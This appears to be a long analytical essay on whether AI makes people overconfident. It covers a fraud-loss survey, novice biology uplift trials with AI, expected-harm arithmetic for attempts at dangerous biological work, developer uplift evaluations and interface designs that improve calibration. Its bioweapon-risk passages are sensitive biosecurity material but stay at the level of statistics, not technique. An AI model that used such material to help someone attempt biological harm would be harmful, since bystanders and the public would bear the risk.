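The claim that overconfident people who take financial advice from AI are more likely to lose money to fraud comes from *AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* (2026), an analysis of a 2024 survey of US adults. The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting people's scores on seven questions about topics such as interest, inflation and bonds from their ratings of their own financial knowledge. Both figures were in standard deviations, so someone with an average self-rating and a score one standard deviation below average had an overconfidence of 1.

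The main result is nearly the opposite of the claim. Among the roughly 3,000 people in the analysis, all of whom believed that fraudsters had targeted them in the past year, those interested in AI financial advice had about 40% *lower* odds of having lost money. Overconfidence weakened this association. Compared with equally overconfident people who weren't interested in AI advice, the odds of a loss for those who were interested were multiplied by

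0.596 × 1.162^m,

where m is overconfidence. At m = 0 this is about 0.60, and at m = 2 it is about 0.80. It reaches 1 only at about 3.4, which is an extreme degree of overconfidence. So among people interested in AI advice, the more overconfident ones lost money more often, but even quite overconfident ones lost it less often than similar people who didn't want AI advice. The paper's conclusion nevertheless refers at one point to a "positive association" between willingness to use AI and fraud losses.

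A survey like this can show who loses money, which may help banks decide whom to warn, but it can't show that AI caused or prevented the losses. Respondents said whether they would be interested in AI advice, not whether they had used any, and in 2024 many had not. Losing money to a scam may also have changed how people felt about AI advice or their own knowledge.

The analysis is also limited to people who believed they had been targeted. Someone who spots and deletes ten scam emails counts as targeted without a loss, while someone who never notices a scam is left out. If people who are good with technology both spot more scams and like the idea of AI advice, interest in AI will appear to protect against losses even if it has no effect.

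Overconfident investors aren't always careless. Rand, McCrae and Martin (2025), in *Retail investors and investment fraud victims*, found that overconfident investors favored background checks on investment professionals, while financially literate investors did not.

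## Biology and the risk of misuse

Someone who overrates their knowledge of biology could hurt other people, by accident or on purpose, whereas an overconfident investor mostly risks their own savings. AI developers and governments worry that chatbots will help untrained people make biological weapons, so researchers have tested how much AI helps novices with biological work. Two trials published in 2026 compared novices who had AI with an internet-only control group. Both were designed to measure skill, so most of their evidence about confidence is incidental.

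### Hard questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a trial run by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only a web search. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most did a single long task, either with AI or without it. The AI users could consult several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

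Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are

odds = p / (1 − p),

where p is the chance of being right. At 5% the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to a chance of 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%. So people with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. On easier questions the two figures differ far more. If people without AI had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate.

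The low scores are partly due to the marking. Many questions asked participants to pick all the true statements from a list, so someone who misjudged one statement out of five got the whole question wrong.

Novices with AI did better than experts who had the internet but no AI on questions about virology (28% against 22%) and about working with human pathogens (41% against 31%). The experts did better on questions about molecular biology. But the best AI model working alone often beat the novices using it, for example by 49% to 25% on the molecular biology questions. Many participants checked the AI's answers or hesitated between models that disagreed, and those who deferred more to the AI, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, tended to do better.

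### Surer and better calibrated

Every 30 minutes, participants gave their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. Those with AI were more confident at every check. Their ratings clustered between 90 and 100, while those of the internet-only group were more spread out. The AI group also rated the tasks as easier. This comparison with web search supports the first premise, that AI raises confidence.

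People with and without AI were both very overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it scored about 35%. The AI group scored higher at every level of stated confidence above 40%, so it was better calibrated.

That result compares answers given with the *same* confidence, and the AI group gave many more answers at the top of the scale. A group can be better calibrated at each level and still be more overconfident on average. In the example below, the scores at 100% confidence come from the trial, and all other figures are invented.

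| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 20, of which 7 right | 80, of which 36 right |
| Answers given with 50% confidence | 80, of which 4 right | 20, of which 2 right |
| Average confidence | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 11% | 38% |
| Overconfidence | 49 points | 52 points |

The AI group does better in both rows of answers, but its average confidence is further from its accuracy. It also gives 44 wrong answers with complete certainty, compared with 13 for the internet-only group. The paper shows the distribution of confidence ratings only in a chart, so the true averages could be higher or lower. The trial therefore shows that equally confident answers are more likely to be right when the novice has AI rather than a search engine. It does not settle the second premise, that AI raises confidence more than it improves results.

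On one task, confidence seems to have risen without any gain in results. About 15 people attempted a virology design problem lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance, but the AI users were more confident throughout. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, which probably left less for the AI to add. People who already have a good source may therefore gain mostly confidence from a chatbot.

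The paper reports how long AI users thought the tasks would have taken them without AI, but not how well they thought they would have done. The trial therefore can't test the third premise, that people become surer of their own knowledge. A few of the users' notes touch on it, though these self-assessments could be accurate. One user felt they were "more finding answers than learning the underlying principles". Another, working on the long virology problem, wrote that by the end they "genuinely understood" the system they had been designing.

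### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could make experiments work, rather than just answer questions about them. At Active Site, a research nonprofit, they gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates, a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. No participant had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and they worked with low-risk materials.

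The tasks resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Three of the five were "core" tasks, and the main measure was how many people completed all three.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
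| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without succeeded in the last row, so it is weak evidence by itself. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though no effect was still plausible. People with AI also learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

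Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate as the product of the chances of finishing each part. Multiplying the internet-only group's three core rates (55% × 18% × 12%) gives 1.2%, well below the 6.6% who finished, because people who do well at one task tend to do well at the others. Even so, someone who succeeds at the first stage has good reason to feel capable and may still have little chance of reaching the end.

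AI could make this mistake more common, because it helped most with the early stages. The AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step the researchers tracked, including getting started, but not at the end. AI users also asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but did not ask for the right ones any sooner.

### What failure teaches

In week 2 and again in week 8, participants rated how much AI had helped, or would have helped, with the tasks. AI users' ratings fell, while the internet-only group came to believe more strongly that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

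Practical work can correct people's beliefs about their performance because they can see failures, such as cells dying, as they happen. Scale AI's participants, by contrast, did not learn their quiz marks as they went along. Active Site's participants could also send in DNA they had made and get test results within a day. In terms of Moore and Healy's formula, this feedback makes people's hunches about their performance more reliable, so they need to rely less on their earlier expectations. For example, if a novice expects an 80% chance of success but their experience so far suggests 20%, giving their expectation a weight of 0.6 produces an estimate of 56%. If repeated failures lower that weight to 0.2, the estimate falls to 32%. The quiz experiment by Jones and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale, as people stopped relying on a chatbot that was always wrong once they saw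 the correct answers.

Practice does not always have this effect. The experienced programmers Becker and colleagues studied still thought AI had sped them up after it had slowed them down. Because they finished their tasks and could not see how long the work would have taken without AI, the lost time was much easier to overlook than a failed experiment would be.

The laboratory ratings were also about the AI, so they show that people lost some faith in the tool but not whether they lost faith in themselves. Hong and colleagues measured general self-confidence, but they report it only for the start of the trial, when the two groups were about equal. They also asked people to rate their own performance on the tasks, and they describe the two groups' ratings as similar. They do not say whether a high rating meant success or failure, so the small gap between the groups is hard to interpret.

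The participants' loss of faith in the AI was partly justified. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. In a trial with current models, participants might therefore succeed more often and lose less faith in the AI, and those who still failed would have less reason to doubt its advice.

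### From confidence to attempts

The fifth premise is that people act on their extra confidence in harmful ways. In the most alarming version, AI makes people who want to hurt others feel more capable, so more of them try, which causes more harm even if nobody has become more skilled.

As with the decision to sue, people decide whether to try by the chance of success they *believe* they have. The harm that follows depends on their *real* chance. Roughly,

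expected harm = attempts × (chance of success × harm from a success + chance of an accident × harm from an accident).

Suppose ten people a year attempt something dangerous, each with a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of causing an accident that hurts somebody. Suppose AI can double their skill, triple the number who try, or both. All these numbers are invented.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes | Expected accidents |
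|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Skill rises, confidence does not | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Confidence rises, skill does not | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Both rise | 30 | 2% | 0.60 | 1.5 |

In the third row, expected successes and accidents both triple, yet a trial that measured only skill would find no uplift and might be reassuring. Expected successes depend on the number of attempts multiplied by skill, so confidence that leads to more attempts also makes any real gain in skill more dangerous.

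Confidence could also matter by making people more persistent. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each try has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, and an overconfident person is more likely to make all 20. But Active Site's participants became less impressed with AI as the weeks went by, so early failures might make people give up.

Forecasters have estimated how far the risk depends on novices' skill. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial. The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or deliberately, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After seeing the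 trial's results, they put the chance at about 0.2%, slightly lower than their earlier estimates.

The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold rise in the success rate therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. These estimates closely fit a simple model in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with novices and the other 0.1 grows in proportion to their success rate. The model gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7% for a fivefold rise and 1.2% for a tenfold rise. On this reading, the forecasters attributed about a third of the 0.3% risk to what novices could do and the rest to other causes, such as accidents in professional laboratories.

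The scenarios varied novices' skill but not their confidence. Some forecasters may have assumed that greater skill would also mean more novices, but the survey can't separate the two effects.

### Why more attempts might not mean more harm

The table assumes that the 20 extra people who try are as capable as the original ten. Many of them are probably less capable, because they would not have tried if they had judged their own ability correctly. If their chance of success is 0.1% instead of 1%, the third row has 0.12 expected successes instead of 0.30, and almost all of the increase disappears.

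Overconfidence can also make the original ten less dangerous. Someone who believes that a chatbot has taught them enough may not look for an experienced partner, and may spend months on an approach that could never work. If this halves their chance of success to 0.5%, the total becomes

(10 × 0.005) + (20 × 0.001) = 0.07,

which is less than before AI. Seeking help, ordering supplies and boasting can all expose a plan, and a person who underestimates the difficulty may also underestimate the need for caution. The police may find a careless beginner more easily than a patient expert.

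Even if these objections are right, expected accidents in the same example still rise from 0.5 to 1.5, and perhaps further if the newcomers are clumsier. So if AI raises confidence without raising skill, the more plausible harm is an increase in failures, some of which hurt people nearby.

The argument also assumes that people hold back mainly because they expect to fail. Most people hold back because they don't want to hurt anyone, and a chatbot that makes them feel competent does not change that. The added confidence would lead to more attempts only among the few who want to cause harm and lack nothing but confidence. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

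No published trial seems to have measured whether AI makes people more willing to attempt something difficult and dangerous. The closest evidence is that more of Active Site's AI users started each task. But they were paid volunteers whom the researchers had asked to attempt all the tasks, so this is weak evidence about whether AI would make someone more willing to commit a crime.

People may also gain confidence from what they hear about AI. In Active Site's study, the internet-only participants grew more confident that AI would have helped them, although it made little difference to those who had it. Experts also overestimated its effect. Before the results came out, their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. A would-be attacker who reads such forecasts could overestimate how much a chatbot would help them before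 ever using one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that publishing its results could draw this kind of attention, but concludes that warning governments and developers was worth the risk.

### Amateurs who mean well

People who mean no harm far outnumber those who do, and only their own sense of what is safe deters them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* only briefly mentions the risk that well-intentioned people will cause harm because they are not cautious enough. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide is an example, though he poisoned only himself.

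AI can make each amateur project safer, for example by warning a hobbyist about a hazard they didn't know about, but it can also lead more people to start risky projects. Suppose 1,000 amateurs begin a risky project each year and one in 1,000 of these projects injures a bystander, causing one injury a year. If AI makes each project a third safer but doubles the number of people who start, there will be 1.33 injuries a year. If it raises the number by only a quarter, there will be 0.83. Whether AI does harm on balance therefore depends on how many more people start because of it, which no trial has measured.

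Neither 2026 trial provides much evidence about safety. The computer-based tasks could not hurt anyone. In the laboratory, safety officers watched the participants continuously, and the organizers had chosen low-risk materials. Someone working at home has neither protection, and may not have the tests that showed Active Site's participants when they had failed. Some mistakes, such as a contaminated sample, can go unnoticed without a test, so working at home may correct overconfidence less well than working in a supervised laboratory.

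The Scale AI and SecureBio researchers suggest that plausible but misleading AI answers may deter misuse better than refusals do. But those answers would also make honest students and hobbyists confident in false information.

### How difficult weapons work looks and how difficult it is

The argument about attempts depends on a gap between perceived and real difficulty, and historians of weapons programs have described such a gap. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that problems with expertise and organization held back past programs more than a lack of written information did. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work, often alongside someone who already has it. Documents can make a process look simple because they leave this knowledge out, and a fluent answer from a chatbot might do the same.

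The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group that underestimated the difficulty of a biological attack. It had money and trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents, with no known casualties. This fits the objection that overconfident actors waste their effort, but wasted effort protects the public only if the people who fail then stop. The sect instead turned to a chemical weapon, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

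The survey by Parry and colleagues suggests that specialists can misjudge the difficulty too. Virologists expected 30% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks, while superforecasters expected 8%, and 6.6% actually did. With only 17 virologists, the difference could be due to chance, but it is also plausible that people who have performed a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn.

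Some biosecurity researchers think that underestimating novices is now the more dangerous mistake. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to protect them. The Active Site trial gives this some support, because more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow human cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. It also gives some support to the other side, because about 19 in 20 participants did not complete the core tasks. However, they had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and a determined person could take longer.

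If Jia and colleagues are right, a novice who feels capable after talking to a chatbot may be less mistaken than the 2025 results suggest, and therefore more dangerous.

### What developers record

AI companies run their own uplift trials before releasing models, though these were rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, found that only Anthropic had reported one for biology. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

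Anthropic reported two further trials in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's report, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with the new model, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and none produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, graders judged no plan to be both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

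These results are grades and error counts for the plans, and they do not measure whether participants believed the plans would work. A participant who makes four critical errors and knows that the plan is hopeless will probably abandon it, while one who makes the same errors but is sure that the plan would work belongs in the third row of the table of attempts, where confidence has risen but skill has not. Developers do not seem to publish data that would distinguish these two cases.

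Newer assessments also focus less on novices. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic accepted that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons and mainly asked whether it could help with new ones. It judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds, so its tests now focus on whether models can replace or speed up experts. The reviewers want Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants. As models improve, AI becomes more likely to raise both confidence and skill, the worst row of the table, than to raise confidence alone.

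Asking participants about their confidence would add little to the cost of a trial. One of Hong's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), says the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and that most of the expense of such trials is fixed. Before the graders reported, each participant could estimate the chance that their plan or experiment would succeed. Researchers could then compare overestimation in the AI and internet-only groups, as the Aalto experiments did for logic problems.

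Willingness to attempt is harder to study, because people are unlikely to answer honestly if asked whether they would build a weapon. Researchers could instead offer a harmless bet. After a few weeks in the laboratory, participants would choose between a certain $20 and a prize of $100 for completing a difficult but safe set of tasks. The prize is the better choice only for people whose chance of success is above 20%. At Active Site's completion rates, it would have been worth about $6 on average. If many more AI users than internet users had chosen it without succeeding more often, the trial would have shown confidence leading to attempts.

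## Interface designs that narrow the gap

A good design has to improve both calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. A warning that made users feel 50% sure of every answer might end most overconfidence, but those users, like Caro, the invented novice who is well calibrated, still couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which a design achieved the first of these aims but not the second. The 300 participants, all novices, looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells with the right answer shown after each, then 100 more with the prediction of an AI that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without the answers or the AI. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious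 than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the AI's verdict.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for a blast, 0 for any other cell). When half the cells are blasts, it is roughly

0.25 + calibration error − discrimination,

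where discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate the two kinds of cell. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50%" gets 0.25. Before seeing the AI, the group that would get the cautious probabilities had a calibration error of 0.063 and a discrimination of 0.058, for a score of about 0.255. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but they were so overconfident that always saying "50%" would have scored slightly better.

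Practice with the cautious AI cut their calibration error to 0.041, while the other two groups did not improve. The researchers described the change with a curve that, leaving out a small general bias, amounts to

real odds = (stated odds)^α,

where α = 1 means perfect calibration. In this group α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. When an average participant said 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, the real chance was at first about 70%, and afterwards about 83%.

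But this group's ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than the other groups' did, and participants showed no sign of having learned which cells deserved more doubt. Instead, they had picked up the AI's general level of caution. The test also came straight after the practice, so the effect may not last.

### Making people think before they see the answer

A person who has already chosen an answer learns something when the AI disagrees with it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea before chatbots were common. 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These obstacles are called "cognitive forcing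 functions", and the main results pool all three.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Choose first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles prevented some of the harm from bad advice, though people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Accuracy over all meals did not rise, so the gain when the AI was wrong must have come with a loss when it was right, of about five percentage points based on the figures. Such a design is worthwhile where copying a mistake does more harm than missing good advice. Participants also found the obstacles more complex to use, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

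The experiment found that people copied fewer mistakes, but it did not compare their confidence in their answers with their accuracy, so it does not show that they judged their own knowledge better. Ward's work on web search is more direct evidence, since people who wrote down their own answers before using Google no longer overestimated how well they would do without it.

Later studies suggest that the details of the design matter. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that working alone before using a language model can support better critical thinking, provided people have enough time. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before they saw its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions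 produced the least overreliance, though not significantly less than asking nothing. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Asking both questions seemed no better than asking one, and possibly worse.

### Explaining the answer back

Eleftheriou and colleagues built a chatbot called Deep3 to test three ways of making students do more of the thinking. In the first, which they call "future-self explanations", the chatbot answers a question, asks the student to explain the answer in their own words, and corrects any misunderstanding. In the second, it presents counterarguments and common misconceptions. In the third, it gives hints and holds back the solution until the student has tried. The 85 participants, mostly university students, each used one of these versions or a standard chatbot to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle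 about weighing coins.

On the concept task, people with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained the answer back rated themselves at 4.32 and scored 2.36. When both measures are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, self-ratings exceeded scores by about 28 points in the first group and 4 points in the second.

| | Own rating | Score | Gap |
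|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 91 | 63 | 28 |
| Explaining the answer back | 83 | 79 | 4 |

The two measures are not strictly comparable, since "I understand this very well" does not mean "I will get full marks". Still, about two-thirds of the narrowing came from higher scores and a third from lower self-ratings. This would be a better outcome than in the blood-cell experiment, where people mainly became more cautious. But with only about 21 people in each group, the difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.073 after correction for multiple comparisons).

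Hints gave the clearest gain in learning. On the coin puzzle, people who used the hint version did better than those who used the standard chatbot by more than one standard deviation (p = 0.002). Eleftheriou and colleagues report that explaining the answer back took more mental effort, but overall workload ratings did not differ significantly among the four versions.

The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that the other versions offered, so the requests for explanations and the hints may not account for all of the improvement. Asking people to explain an answer back tests whether they understood it, but not whether it is correct, so someone could explain perfectly why bromide can replace chloride and still be poisoned by taking it.

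### Feedback on one's own accuracy

Novices seldom find out how often they are right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether a short lesson could make up for this. Their 249 participants answered six logic problems and could change each answer after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was right on four of the six. Participants then guessed how many they had got right. Some took a lesson of four problems, which gave the right answers and explained their mistakes. Finally, everyone did six more problems with the AI.

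People who overestimated their first score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among people who judged their score correctly. They also got fewer problems right (45% against 61%). He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself makes people rely on AI too little. Relying on AI too little could also make people more likely to overestimate their score. The AI was right two-thirds of the time, so people who rejected its advice tended to score lower, and the lower a person's score, the easier it is to overestimate.

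The lesson seemed to improve self-assessment. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves, and rose only from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, which could be chance. He et al. suspect that the lesson made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the change too, since a six-question score depends heavily on luck and both groups moved toward the overall average of 57%.

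Telling people whether each answer was right may not be enough to correct their overconfidence. Participants in the blood-cell experiment saw the right answer after each of their first 100 judgments and were still very overconfident, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier research in which such feedback did not improve calibration. The feedback did help people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues stop relying on a chatbot that was always wrong, but noticing an unreliable source is easier than working out how sure to be of each answer. Trainers can also give personal feedback on calibration, but they often need 100 or more answers to estimate someone's error, which is more than a person with one lawsuit can supply.

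Later work has tried to change confidence directly. Colombatto and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, who asked people to think of their answer as a bet or to consider how it might be wrong. These exercises helped people rely on AI more appropriately when choosing between fixed options, but were not enough on their own.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, are easy to misread. They write that "shaping" self-confidence can improve the performance of a person and an AI together by nearly 50%, but they never gave people an intervention to shape it. Their 121 participants read short summaries of company earnings calls, predicted whether each share price would rise or fall, and could revise the prediction after seeing an AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to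 its answer this often:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person was confident | 28% | 21% |
| Person was unsure | 41% | 43% |

Unsure people accepted correct advice 48% more often than confident people did, and confident people accepted wrong advice 52% less often than unsure people did. To gain both benefits, a system would have to lower people's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong. A system that could detect when the AI was wrong could withhold the advice instead. The percentages measure how often people switched, not how many predictions they got right.

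People were more confident in their predictions after reading a positively or negatively worded summary than after reading a neutral one with the same facts, and the researchers suggest using tone to adjust confidence. But this would make people more confident without telling them anything new about the company, which is the problem a good design should fix.

### Chatbots that show how sure they are

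If a chatbot displayed an accurate confidence figure beside each answer, novices would know which answers to check without judging the subject themselves. The figures are not accurate enough yet. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. Much like Moore and Healy's students, the models also lowered their confidence too little on harder questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that good calibration on general questions may not carry over to specialized domains, and that people may trust a precise number too much even when it is right on average.

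*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which opening an answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted the answer and relied on it. It matters more, though, whether a design makes people surer of right answers than of wrong ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked uncertainty at different levels of detail, from single words to the whole answer. The level of detail changed how confident people were in their own final answers. They were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but by about the same amount with every display. In *To Trust or to Think*, showing people a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure worked no better than showing an explanation alone.

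Accurate confidence figures could even make novices less well calibrated. An AI that is right 94% of the time has to display probabilities close to 0% or 100% most of the time, and people who are already overconfident may copy that certainty. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this copying worsened calibration for the initially overconfident majority. But a more cautious AI may hurt people's decisions while they are using it, even if it helps them learn to judge for themselves. Research cited in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* found that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI sounds surer than it should, because they then take more of its good advice. The paper suggests keeping the accurate figure available and clearly labeling any cautious version meant for teaching.

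A chatbot can also reduce overconfidence by declining to answer some questions. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its users believe that about 85% of its answers are right. If it declines 20 questions, of which it would have got 12 wrong, it gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, or 90%. Users who still believe 85% are now slightly too skeptical instead of slightly too trusting. However, they never see the eight right answers it withheld, and the benefit disappears if they make a worse guess of their own instead of asking someone who knows.

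### Disclaimers and referrals

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a line saying that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested much more detailed warnings, which lowered trust without making people surer about when to rely on AI. Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only the standard line. The other 384 read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. All participants then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

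Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 without them. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did, and adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference. People who knew less about AI started out with more trust and lost more of it. This study measured knowledge of AI with a two-question test, whereas the Aalto study used self-ratings.

The experiment could not show whether this was an improvement because it did not measure whether participants relied on good answers and rejected bad ones. The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI to a traditional web search for medical questions, which leaves them worse off if the AI's answers are better than what they would find by searching. The cards also required more attention than most users would give, since participants had to wait five seconds on each one, rate its importance and later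 write a reflection.

There is little evidence that moving a short disclaimer around the page helps. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner, or with no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. But those who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the ratings may not be a reliable measure. In written comments, some people took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted the AI more.

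*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to questions about mental health. Of these answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share recommending a professional was 95% when the question seemed to come from a patient or caregiver and 66% when it seemed to come from a clinician.

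Advice that appears almost every time tells a patient little about their own case. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot about a symptom urgently need a doctor, and that it refers all 10 of them along with 85 of the other 90. The chance that a referred person is an urgent case is then

10 / (10 + 85) = 10.5%,

barely more than the 10% they started with. A referral would help more if the chatbot reserved it for people who need it and said how soon they should go. This argument is weaker for mental health, where a professional may be the right answer to most of the questions in the study.

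It is unclear whether people follow these referrals. Few chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey relied on the chatbot alone, but many may have planned to ask someone else anyway.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

An explanation can help a novice spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts showing how an AI had reached its decisions. Adding explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and increased their trust in the AI. These ratings alone can't show whether people understood the decisions better.

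Some explanations do improve accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question. Those who read the model's explanation became more confident and more accurate, so their extra confidence was at least partly justified. However, predicting a model's answer is a different task from judging whether that answer is true.

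It seems to help if an explanation includes the case against the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that listing both the merits and the demerits of an answer reduced the risk of people accepting a wrong one. This format was the most helpful for people who had some familiarity with a problem but were not confident of solving it. For people unsure of their ability, a short summary of the model's reasoning was the worst kind of explanation. Many chatbots now display something similar while they work. Koch describes a similar result from von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations improved people's judgment of their own knowledge when the explanations showed how the AI's reasoning differed from theirs.

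Telling users what would make an answer wrong suits novices, who usually can't supply the objections to a one-sided argument as an expert can. For example, if a chatbot tells a tenant that they can withhold rent, and adds that this would be wrong if their lease or local law requires notice first, the tenant knows to check both for that requirement.

### Friction outside the laboratory

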